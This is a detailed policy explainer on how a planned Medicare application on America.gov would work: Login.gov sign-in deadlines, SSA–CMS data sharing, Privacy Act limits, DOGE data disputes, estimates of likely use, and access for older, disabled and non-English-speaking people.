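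Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* notes that Medicare.gov lets people choose between Login.gov and commercial sign-in services, and that the memo allows agencies to keep the commercial services for people who already rely on them. However, agencies must promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts and phase out alternatives that no longer serve a particular need.

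America.gov may offer fewer sign-in options than Medicare.gov. If it accepts only Login.gov, someone who uses ID.me for Medicare.gov would have to open another account and perhaps prove their identity again. The memo gives GSA a year to explore whether Login.gov could accept identity checks that commercial companies have already done, which would spare people the second check.

The table combines the main deadlines in the memo and the order. SSA and CMS are on OMB's list of "high impact" service providers, so their deadline is a year earlier than most agencies'.

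| Deadline | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | All agencies | Send OMB a list of their public websites that have a sign-in |
| 28 December 2026 | OMB | Tell agencies how to connect to America.gov |
| 27 February 2027 | GSA | Publish a guide to using Login.gov; report on ways to stop asking people for the same information |
| 28 April 2027 | All agencies | Assess the identity risks of each online service |
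| 31 August 2027 | SSA, CMS and other high-impact providers | Offer Login.gov on existing websites for their high-impact services, or explain why they can't |
| End of February 2028 | The same providers | Report how many people use each sign-in and how well it works |
| 31 August 2028 | Agencies in general | Offer Login.gov on all other websites the memo covers, or explain why they can't |

Several of these dates fall after "early 2027", but that doesn't have to delay the Medicare application. SSA and Medicare.gov already accept Login.gov, and SSA can finish its risk assessment before April.

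That assessment determines how much proof people have to give. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to avoid obstacles that the risk doesn't justify, and to track how many people fail the checks or give up. Joining Medicare doesn't send money to a bank account, so a false application is less tempting to a thief than changing someone's pension payments. But the planned application would display job history and benefit records, which is a good reason for a strict check.

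Under the memo, an agency that serves both individuals and their representatives must offer Login.gov to the individuals but can choose whether to offer it to the representatives. A daughter who helps her father apply may therefore have no proper way to sign in as his helper. She could easily use his password instead, but the system would then record her actions as his.

Login.gov also has a mixed record. In March 2023, GSA's inspector general found that officials had misled other agencies by claiming that Login.gov met a federal identity standard when it didn't. GSA later promised to add facial recognition to meet the standard. Nextgov reports that in July 2026 GAO still saw fraud threats and technical problems to fix. It also reports that GSA and the National Design Studio are redesigning the service. The redesign may make Login.gov easier to use, but it would also change the sign-in around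 the time Medicare applications are due to start.

### From application to coverage

An application for Parts A and B on America.gov would need roughly the following steps, inferred from how SSA and CMS divide the work now and from the demonstration video.

1. The person signs in, and Login.gov confirms their identity. SSA uses their name, date of birth and Social Security number to find the right record.
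2. With the person's permission, America.gov asks SSA for the facts that affect eligibility. These include their age and whether they have 40 quarters of work.
3. The person checks the information, adds what the government doesn't know, and submits the application to SSA.
4. SSA decides whether they qualify, which enrollment period applies, when coverage starts and whether they owe a penalty.
5. SSA sends the result to CMS. CMS updates its enrollment records, assigns a Medicare number and has a card mailed.
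6. SSA or CMS sends a status message back to America.gov.

The second step could share much less personal information than the demonstration suggests. SSA makes the decision and already has the earnings record, so it could send America.gov only a confirmation that the person has enough work for free Part A. Showing the full job history would let people spot a missing year, but it would send decades of wage records through another website. The site could offer the full history only to people who want to check it.

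The last step is harder than it looks because "approved" may mean only that SSA has accepted the application, and CMS's records may not show it yet. Private plans check CMS's records before they enroll someone, so a person who tries to join a drug plan an hour after seeing "approved" on America.gov might find that the plan can't confirm their Medicare coverage. A good tracker would show SSA's decision and CMS's update separately.

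The simplest way to connect the systems would be for America.gov to pass a signed-in user to SSA's existing application without a second sign-in. The site could instead collect the user's answers itself and exchange messages with SSA, which is closer to what the video shows. The riskiest design would copy agency records into a new database for America.gov to search. The order appears to rule out at least some versions of that design, since under section 2(c) the site will not create "a centralized Federal system of records concerning the American people".

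### Existing links between SSA and CMS

SSA has handled enrollment since Medicare began in the 1960s, when it also ran the program. In 1977 the government moved the program to a new agency, now CMS, but left enrollment with SSA because it had the earnings records and a network of local offices.

SSA and CMS already exchange a lot of data. SSA tells CMS who has joined Parts A and B, who qualifies for Extra Help with drug costs, and who has to pay a higher premium because of their income. CMS tells SSA when to deduct private plan premiums from people's Social Security benefits. For the fifth step, America.gov would need new links to both agencies, but the link between SSA and CMS already exists.

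Existing links can also go wrong. In August 2006, an error in the data behind those premium deductions led the government to mistakenly refund about 230,000 people an average of $215 each. Many then had to pay the money back. A similar mistake in an enrollment message could leave two agencies with different start dates for the same person, and America.gov would need a way to determine which date was right.

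A closer precedent is the Federal Data Services Hub, which CMS built for the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. When someone applies for marketplace coverage, the hub checks their Social Security number and citizenship with SSA, their income with the IRS, and their immigration status with the Department of Homeland Security. It relays the results without keeping a central file of everyone's records. This shows that agencies can check a person's details within seconds while each keeps its own data.

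On 27 October 2013, a network failure at a contractor's data center took the hub offline and stopped online marketplace applications across the country. If America.gov relied on a similar service and it failed on the last day of an enrollment period, people would need another way to apply or an extension.

Checking job coverage would be harder, since employers usually confirm it on a paper form. CMS may already have some of this information, because federal law requires insurers to report many people's workplace coverage so that CMS can tell which insurer should pay first. These reports could help someone who already has Part A and wants to add Part B, because CMS can match the report to their Medicare record. They would help much less with people who aren't in Medicare yet.

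### How old are the systems?

SSA's core systems are old. In 2016, GAO listed the systems that decide retirement benefits among the government's oldest. They were about 31 years old and had 162 subsystems. SSA had more than 60 million lines of code in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. It has since updated parts of its technology, so these figures describe its 2016 systems better than its current ones.

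Old code can be reliable, and these systems pay tens of millions of people every month. But they are difficult to change because a small edit may affect rules that programmers wrote decades ago. Older systems also tend to process updates in batches, often overnight, which would limit how current a tracker could be. Until 2025, planned downtime made SSA's online accounts unavailable for 29 hours a week, but SSA has since made them available around the clock.

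Less is public about the condition of CMS's enrollment database. The systems that pay Medicare claims also use a lot of old COBOL, but they are separate, and America.gov could take enrollments without changing how Medicare pays hospitals.

The National Design Studio can therefore build a modern application while leaving the old systems in place. This is much quicker than replacing them, and SSA already does something similar with its own online application. The proposal from former officials that Robles covered would also change the underlying systems, for state benefit programs as well as federal ones. Including the states would help people with low incomes, who may also need to apply to their state for Medicaid or a Medicare Savings Program when they join Medicare.

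### The law on sharing records

The main law is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally stops a federal agency from giving a person's records to anyone else, including another agency, without the person's written consent. The most important of its roughly one dozen exceptions here is "routine use", which lets an agency share a record for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for, as long as the agency has described that use in a public notice. SSA can send enrollment data to CMS without asking each person because running Medicare is a routine use.

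Consent is the simplest basis for connecting America.gov to agency systems, and the demonstration starts by asking for permission. People can already consent online because a 2019 law led OMB to make agencies accept digital consent forms. The request needs to be specific because most people would probably click through a broad one just as quickly as a narrow one. "Let SSA confirm that I have 40 quarters of work" covers one fact for one purpose, while "Let America.gov access my federal records" could cover almost anything.

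The August memo encourages a more limited kind of sharing, in which agencies fill in their forms with details that users have already given Login.gov, such as a name and address, if the users agree. The Office of Management and Budget warns agencies to consider the privacy risks when someone gave the information for a different purpose. This part of the memo concerns information that users provide themselves, so it doesn't give America.gov access to SSA's earnings records.

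Earnings records have extra protection because much of the information comes from tax forms. Tax law makes it a crime for officials to disclose this information without authority, although people can consent to its release. The order's exemption for tax filing doesn't change these rules. A Medicare application that displayed a person's wages would have to satisfy tax law as well as the Privacy Act.

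Agencies must follow further rules when they compare computerized records to decide who qualifies for benefits. They need a written computer-matching agreement that explains the purpose, the legal authority, which data they will compare and how long they will keep it. A board inside each agency has to approve the agreement, and the public gets at least 30 days' notice. An agreement lasts up to 18 months and can be extended for one year. Before denying or cutting a benefit because of a match, an agency generally has to verify the information and give the person a chance to dispute it.

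America.gov may not need a new agreement. If SSA checks only its own records, there may be no matching of records between agencies. But checking immigration status or VA records could require an agreement, and the marketplace hub relies on such agreements. A notice of a new agreement in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, would suggest that the Medicare application was getting close.

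The Privacy Act also lets people see their records and ask for corrections. They would need to have SSA correct its own record, because changing a number on America.gov's review page might affect only that application. SSA usually corrects earnings only within three years, three months and 15 days after the year they were earned, with exceptions for some errors. Someone who first notices a missing year from the 1990s when applying for Medicare may need one of those exceptions.

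### The order on information silos

On 20 March 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14243, on "eliminating information silos". It directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records so they can find waste, fraud and abuse. It also directs agencies to remove their own rules that block sharing, as far as the law allows.

An executive order can't repeal the Privacy Act, so this one doesn't let America.gov collect Medicare applicants' records as it likes. The order is meant to catch fraud, which has little to do with making a form easier to fill in, but it affects what might happen to the records later. An agency can often permit a new "routine use" of records by publishing a notice and waiting 30 days, without asking Congress or the people the records are about.

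Privacy advocates already had reasons to worry about SSA's data. In 2025, unions and a retirees' group sued to keep DOGE staff out of the agency's records, arguing that the staff had no need to see personal information about nearly everyone in the country. The government argued that the staff needed the data to modernize SSA's systems and detect fraud. A federal judge restricted their access, but the Supreme Court allowed it in June 2025 while the case continued.

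That August, Charles Borges, then SSA's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud system without proper security oversight. SSA replied that the data was in a secure environment walled off from the internet and that it knew of no breach. In January 2026, the government told the court that DOGE staff at SSA had shared data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved. That admission makes general assurances about safe data handling harder to accept.

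Kniep describes Edward Coristine, who worked for DOGE, as America.gov's lead engineer, a more definite role than most launch reports gave him. His involvement helps explain why critics of DOGE may want stronger proof than a promise from the team that built the site, but it isn't evidence that anyone working on America.gov has misused records.

Another objection is that agencies reuse data for purposes people didn't expect. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security expanded SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, so that states could use Social Security numbers to check voters' citizenship. The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued, arguing that the government was pooling records unlawfully. The administration defended the system as a lawful way to verify citizenship. Someone who gives SSA information when enrolling in Medicare might reasonably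 ask whether it could end up in a similar system.

The government's main answer for America.gov is section 2(c), the promise not to create a central system of records. The commitment is meaningful, but the legal term "system of records" covers only a group of records that an agency controls and looks up by a person's name, number or other identifier. A large collection of data that staff search in some other way might not count. Login.gov already keeps account records that GSA can look up by person, so the promise can't mean that no central list of users exists.

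Bureaucracy Times also argues that even if every agency keeps its own records, one Login.gov account could open all of them, and the order doesn't explain what logs that account would leave. A log showing that someone visited a Medicare application, a disability service and a veterans' program on the same afternoon could reveal a good deal about their health without containing any medical files.

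GSA would presumably reply that Login.gov user data is private by default and used only for purposes related to identity verification, as the *Login.gov Program Roadmap* promises. A shared sign-in may also protect people better than several old passwords. The disagreement is mostly about who enforces the limits on data use. OMB could address part of it by requiring short retention periods for logs, separate consent for each agency and a public record of which officials can see the data.

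### Phone, mail and local offices

The order doesn't allow America.gov to become the only way to get a service. Kniep reports that phone, mail and walk-in service must all remain. Some Medicare applicants need these options because they don't use the internet, can't pass an online identity check, or have original documents that SSA staff need to see.

But the order's protection, as Kniep describes it, sets no minimum number of offices or staff and no limit on waiting times, so callers could still face long waits even if phone lines stay open. Executive orders also normally state that they create no rights that people can enforce in court, and a later president can revoke them.

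In the August memo, the Office of Management and Budget describes phone, in-person and paper contact as "more costly and often less secure" than good online services. The office therefore has a financial reason to move people online, even while the older options stay open, and it is due to write the instructions for America.gov.

In March 2025, SSA announced that people would no longer be able to prove their identity by phone for benefit claims, so those who couldn't do it online would have to visit an office. After an outcry, it exempted Medicare and disability applications, and in April it dropped the restriction for the remaining claims. An SSA plan that became public later that year aimed to cut visits to local offices by about half. If most of the people who stop visiting can finish their business online, lines could get shorter for everyone else. But people with complicated Medicare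 applications will probably wait the longest if SSA cuts staff before the online services work well.

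## How many people could use America.gov for Medicare?

More than 68 million people are in Medicare, but only about 3 million a year are likely to have an application to file on America.gov. Most members joined long ago, and the government enrolls many new members automatically. Perhaps 20 million people compare plans each autumn and could use the answers the site already gives. Google's figure of 100 million people is for federal services in general.

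### Google's 100 million

The figure appears in the description attached to Kelly's post for Google, the kind of short text that search engines show under a link. The description says Google is using Gemini to "help 100 million people access federal services faster".

The figure could be a forecast, a target or the number of people who use the services involved. It can't be a count of users, because Google published the post on the morning of the launch. The sentence includes no date or basis for the figure. Oberoi and The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026) both covered Google's part in the site, but neither repeated the figure.

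The figure can't be a count of Medicare members either. KFF's *Medicare 101* (2026) puts membership at more than 68 million, so even if every member used America.gov, Google would need about 30 million other users to reach it.

It wouldn't be hard to find 100 million people who deal with large federal programs. The White House's *Putting the Public First* (2021) counted about 45 million people managing student loans. Adding Medicare's members brings the total to 113 million, counting anyone in both groups twice. More than 10 million people a month try to use the VA's digital tools, according to *Modernizing Critical Healthcare Systems with CMS*, a page from the former US Digital Service. The 100 million figure is modest if it means everyone who deals with a few large federal programs, but very ambitious if it means people who will use the chatbot, because that would be more than a third of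 American adults.

The number may have come from Login.gov, which has more than 100 million accounts and which the America.gov order makes the site's sign-in. This is a guess, though, and the number of accounts isn't quite the number of people, since some people open more than one.

### How many people would have an application to file?

About 4.1 million Americans a year are turning 65, close to the highest number ever, because people born in the largest baby boom years are reaching that age. SSA automatically enrolls those who already receive Social Security, and the rest have to apply for Medicare.

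The share of people enrolled in Medicare automatically has fallen sharply. Supporters of the BENES Act, a 2020 law that simplified some of Medicare's enrollment rules, cited figures showing that 92% of eligible 65-year-olds were taking Social Security in 2002 but only 60% in 2016. The share is probably lower now because the full retirement age has risen from 66 to 67, which gives people another reason to delay claiming Social Security.

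A second group took Part A at 65, kept working, and will need to add Part B when they leave their jobs. Roughly 5 million people have Part A without Part B. If they wait five years on average, about a fifth of them, or 1 million people, would apply each year. The five-year wait is an assumption, and some of these people will never join Part B.

| | If SSA enrolls 60% automatically | If SSA enrolls 50% automatically |
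|---|---|---|
| People turning 65 who have to apply | 4.1 million × 40% = 1.64 million | 4.1 million × 50% = 2.05 million |
| People adding Part B later | 1 million | 1 million |
| Applications a year | About 2.6 million | About 3.1 million |

Even the higher total is less than 5% of Medicare's membership and about 3% of Google's 100 million. Fewer still would apply through America.gov, because some people will apply by phone, at a local office or directly on SSA's site. Someone who claims a Social Security pension and Medicare together may also need a different application from the one in the demonstration video.

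Disabled people under 65 would add little to the total, since nearly all of them are enrolled in Medicare automatically. They could still use the site to ask questions.

A few million applications a year is still a lot of paperwork, and a mistake in one can be expensive for decades. The estimate mainly shows that Medicare applications alone can't make America.gov a mass service.

### Comparing plans

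Far more people could use the site during open enrollment. Earlier KFF research found that about seven in ten people in Medicare did not compare their options in a given year. If that still holds, roughly 20 million people do compare their options each year.

In the years KFF studied, only about one in ten people with a private Medicare plan voluntarily switched to another. Between 55 and 60 million people now have a Medicare Advantage plan or a separate drug plan, so 5 or 6 million might switch in an ordinary year. The number could be higher this year if many insurers have dropped plans or raised prices.

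Medicare's largest audience on America.gov is therefore probably people with questions, and the first phase can already serve them. But general answers are of limited help to someone choosing a plan. According to *Medicare Open Enrollment Begins October 15* (2026), people can use a Medicare.gov account to check whether their plan is changing, enter their prescriptions, find the cheapest pharmacy for those drugs, and see whether their doctors are in a plan's network. America.gov can explain why each of these matters, but without an account it can't keep a list of someone's drugs and price it against every local plan.

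That article was based on Medicare's advice and appeared two weeks after America.gov launched, but it doesn't mention the new site. *Welcome to Medicare*, the Medicare.gov home page, has also been sending visitors to its own plan finder during open enrollment. This makes sense because America.gov would only send people back to Medicare.gov to choose a plan. It also means the agency that runs Medicare has given its members little reason to start on another site.

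### Is Medicare the site's main use?

Most descriptions of America.gov mention Medicare, but they usually mention passports first. The order of examples in launch reports gives some idea of what people were told the site was for, but it is weak evidence because reporters often take it from a press release or from each other.

New Vision's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, gives Trump's own examples. TechRadar's *America.gov wants AI to deal with government bureaucracy for you* is a review by a journalist who tried the site.

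| Where the examples appear | What comes first | Where Medicare comes |
|---|---|---|
| America.gov's "coming soon" page, as Oberoi describes it | Medicare | First of three |
| CNN's report, quoted by Slashdot | Passport renewal | Second of three |
| TechRadar | Passports | Second of four |
| Trump at the launch, in New Vision | A new passport | Not named, but "health and retirement benefits" come next |
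| Scribner's list of launch tasks | Replacing a Social Security card | Sixth of seven, for comparing plans |
| The News International | Passport renewal | Not mentioned |

Only the site's own list puts Medicare first, and that list covers the second phase. The White House also gave Medicare prominence at the launch by having Oz, who runs CMS, demonstrate the site. But none of the five suggested questions Kniep found on the home page was about Medicare, and Google's description doesn't mention any particular service.

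The State Department has published rules and a start date for its passport pilot, while the Medicare application exists only as a video. The department also issues more than 20 million passport books and cards in a typical year, several times the likely number of Medicare applications.

Medicare is one of the two standard examples of how people could use America.gov, but calling it the main use goes too far. It is a good example because nearly every American will eventually deal with it and the current process involves more than one agency, but we can't infer much from that about how often people will use the site for it.

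### Usage so far

Neither the White House nor GSA seems to have announced how many people have used America.gov or how many of their questions were about Medicare. Open enrollment runs until 7 December, so complete figures for the season can't exist yet.

When usage figures come out, they may be hard to interpret. People use the site without accounts, so GSA can count questions or visits much more easily than individuals. Someone who asks about Part B on a phone and again on a laptop could look like two users. Google's prediction about 100 million *people* may therefore be impossible to check while the site stays anonymous.

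CMS's plan enrollment figures will show how many people are in each plan in January, but not which website, broker or relative helped them choose it. The most informative number would be how many people asked a Medicare question on America.gov, followed a link to SSA and finished an application there. GSA and SSA would have to measure that together, preferably without identifying anyone.

Counting should become easier after the second phase starts, because applicants will sign in and SSA will have a record of each application. SSA could then report how many applications came through America.gov, how many people gave up partway, and how often its staff had to ask for something missing.

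### Older people online

About 90% of Americans aged 65 and over use the internet, according to Pew Research Center surveys from the mid-2020s. That age group has about 60 million people, so about 6 million do not use the internet.

Most people who would use the Medicare application are at the young end of the group, though. Pew found that nearly everyone aged 50 to 64, the next people to turn 65, was online. Lack of internet access is a bigger obstacle for an 85-year-old who wants to compare drug plans than for a 64-year-old about to apply for Part B.

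Many older people who are online may still be uncomfortable with a chatbot. In early 2025, only about 10% of people over 65 told Pew that they had ever used ChatGPT. The share is surely higher now, but many people will first use a chatbot on a government website. They may not know that they can ask follow-up questions, or that a fluent answer can be wrong. America.gov advises users to double-check important information, as Oberoi notes, but someone new to chatbots may not know how.

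Some people will also be wary of using the site. New Vision cites a CNN poll in which 82% of Americans expressed concern about the pace of AI development, though that is very different from refusing to ask a chatbot about a deadline. TechRadar's reviewer found the current site useful but thought that handling passports and Medicare would "require a lot more trust". In the second phase, applicants will need that trust when they are about to open their government records, which is a bad moment for anyone who is nervous.

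The sign-in will probably stop more people than the chatbot will. Early figures come from Medicare.gov, which recently added Login.gov, ID.me and CLEAR as ways to sign in. Briefly's *CMS touts early uses of new biometric verification tools for Medicare.gov* reports that 25% of users and 60% of people opening new accounts chose one of these within the first five or six days. About 90% of people opening new accounts had already proved their identity elsewhere.

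These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a secondhand summary of CMS's own publicity and cover less than a week. They also exclude people who have not yet enrolled, the group that matters most for the planned application. According to Medicare's advice to new members, people can create a Medicare.gov account only after signing up and receiving a Medicare number.

People who can't pass an online identity check can prove their identity in person, according to Medicare's 2027 handbook, but they then lose most of the convenience of applying from home.

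### Language and disability

America.gov accepts spoken questions in three languages. One is French, which is a strange choice because Chinese, Vietnamese and Tagalog are all more common among older Americans who have trouble with English.

CMS has estimated that about 8% of people in Medicare have limited English, and that around half of them speak Spanish. With 68 million members, that is about 5.4 million people, including some 2.7 million who speak a language other than Spanish. Many could probably type a question in their own language, since both Gemini and Grok can handle dozens of languages. It isn't clear how well the site supports this, and the official pages it links to are mostly in English, with some in Spanish. A Vietnamese speaker might get a clear explanation of Part B and then reach an application they can't read. Both SSA and Medicare offer free interpreters by phone, so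 for now calling is often the better choice.

Voice input could help people with poor eyesight or stiff hands, and a written chat suits deaf people better than a phone line. Uploading a letter is less convenient because the site takes PDFs, while most letters from SSA and Medicare arrive on paper. People first have to scan the letter or know how to turn a photo into a PDF. Federal law requires government websites to work with screen readers and similar tools, but many federal sites fall short, and only testing with disabled users would show how America.gov compares.

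### People who help a parent or spouse

Relatives may be some of the site's heaviest users, since they don't need anyone's permission to ask it a question. For example, a daughter can find out what to ask her father, such as whether his insurance comes from a job he still has.

Medicare requires the member's written permission before it gives personal information to anyone else, including family, and has a form for this. That permission doesn't automatically cover SSA, which has its own rules. SSA doesn't accept an ordinary power of attorney as authority to manage someone's benefits.

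America.gov could copy SSA's existing online application, which a helper can fill in but the applicant has to sign, either on the screen or on a paper copy that SSA mails out. A daughter could then fill in the form while her father kept control of the decision. If America.gov followed the passport pilot, he would have to fill it in himself. Scribner notes that the "coming soon" page invites suggestions for what to add, and a proper sign-in for helpers would be a good one.

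### SSA's staff and phone lines

People who can't use the website will depend on SSA staff, whose numbers have fallen. In February 2025, the agency announced a plan to cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. Later that year, it moved roughly 1,000 employees from local offices to its national phone line.

By SSA's figures, the average wait on the phone line fell from about half an hour in early 2025 to less than ten minutes by that autumn. Waits probably did get shorter, but by less than these figures suggest, because SSA counted every accepted callback as a wait of zero, even if the call came an hour or two later. The figures are also more than a year old, so they aren't a reliable guide to waits in 2027.

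AARP objected to SSA's short-lived plan to end identity checks by phone, arguing that people in rural areas might have to take time off work and drive for hours to fill in paperwork. AARP was objecting to the loss of an alternative to the website, so the same objection would apply to America.gov if phone and office service officially continued but became too slow to use.

A good online application could free some staff to help these people, but the effect would be limited. SSA's phone line receives tens of millions of calls a year, mostly about pensions, disability claims, payments and Social Security cards. Even if all 3 million Medicare applicants stopped calling, most of those calls would remain.
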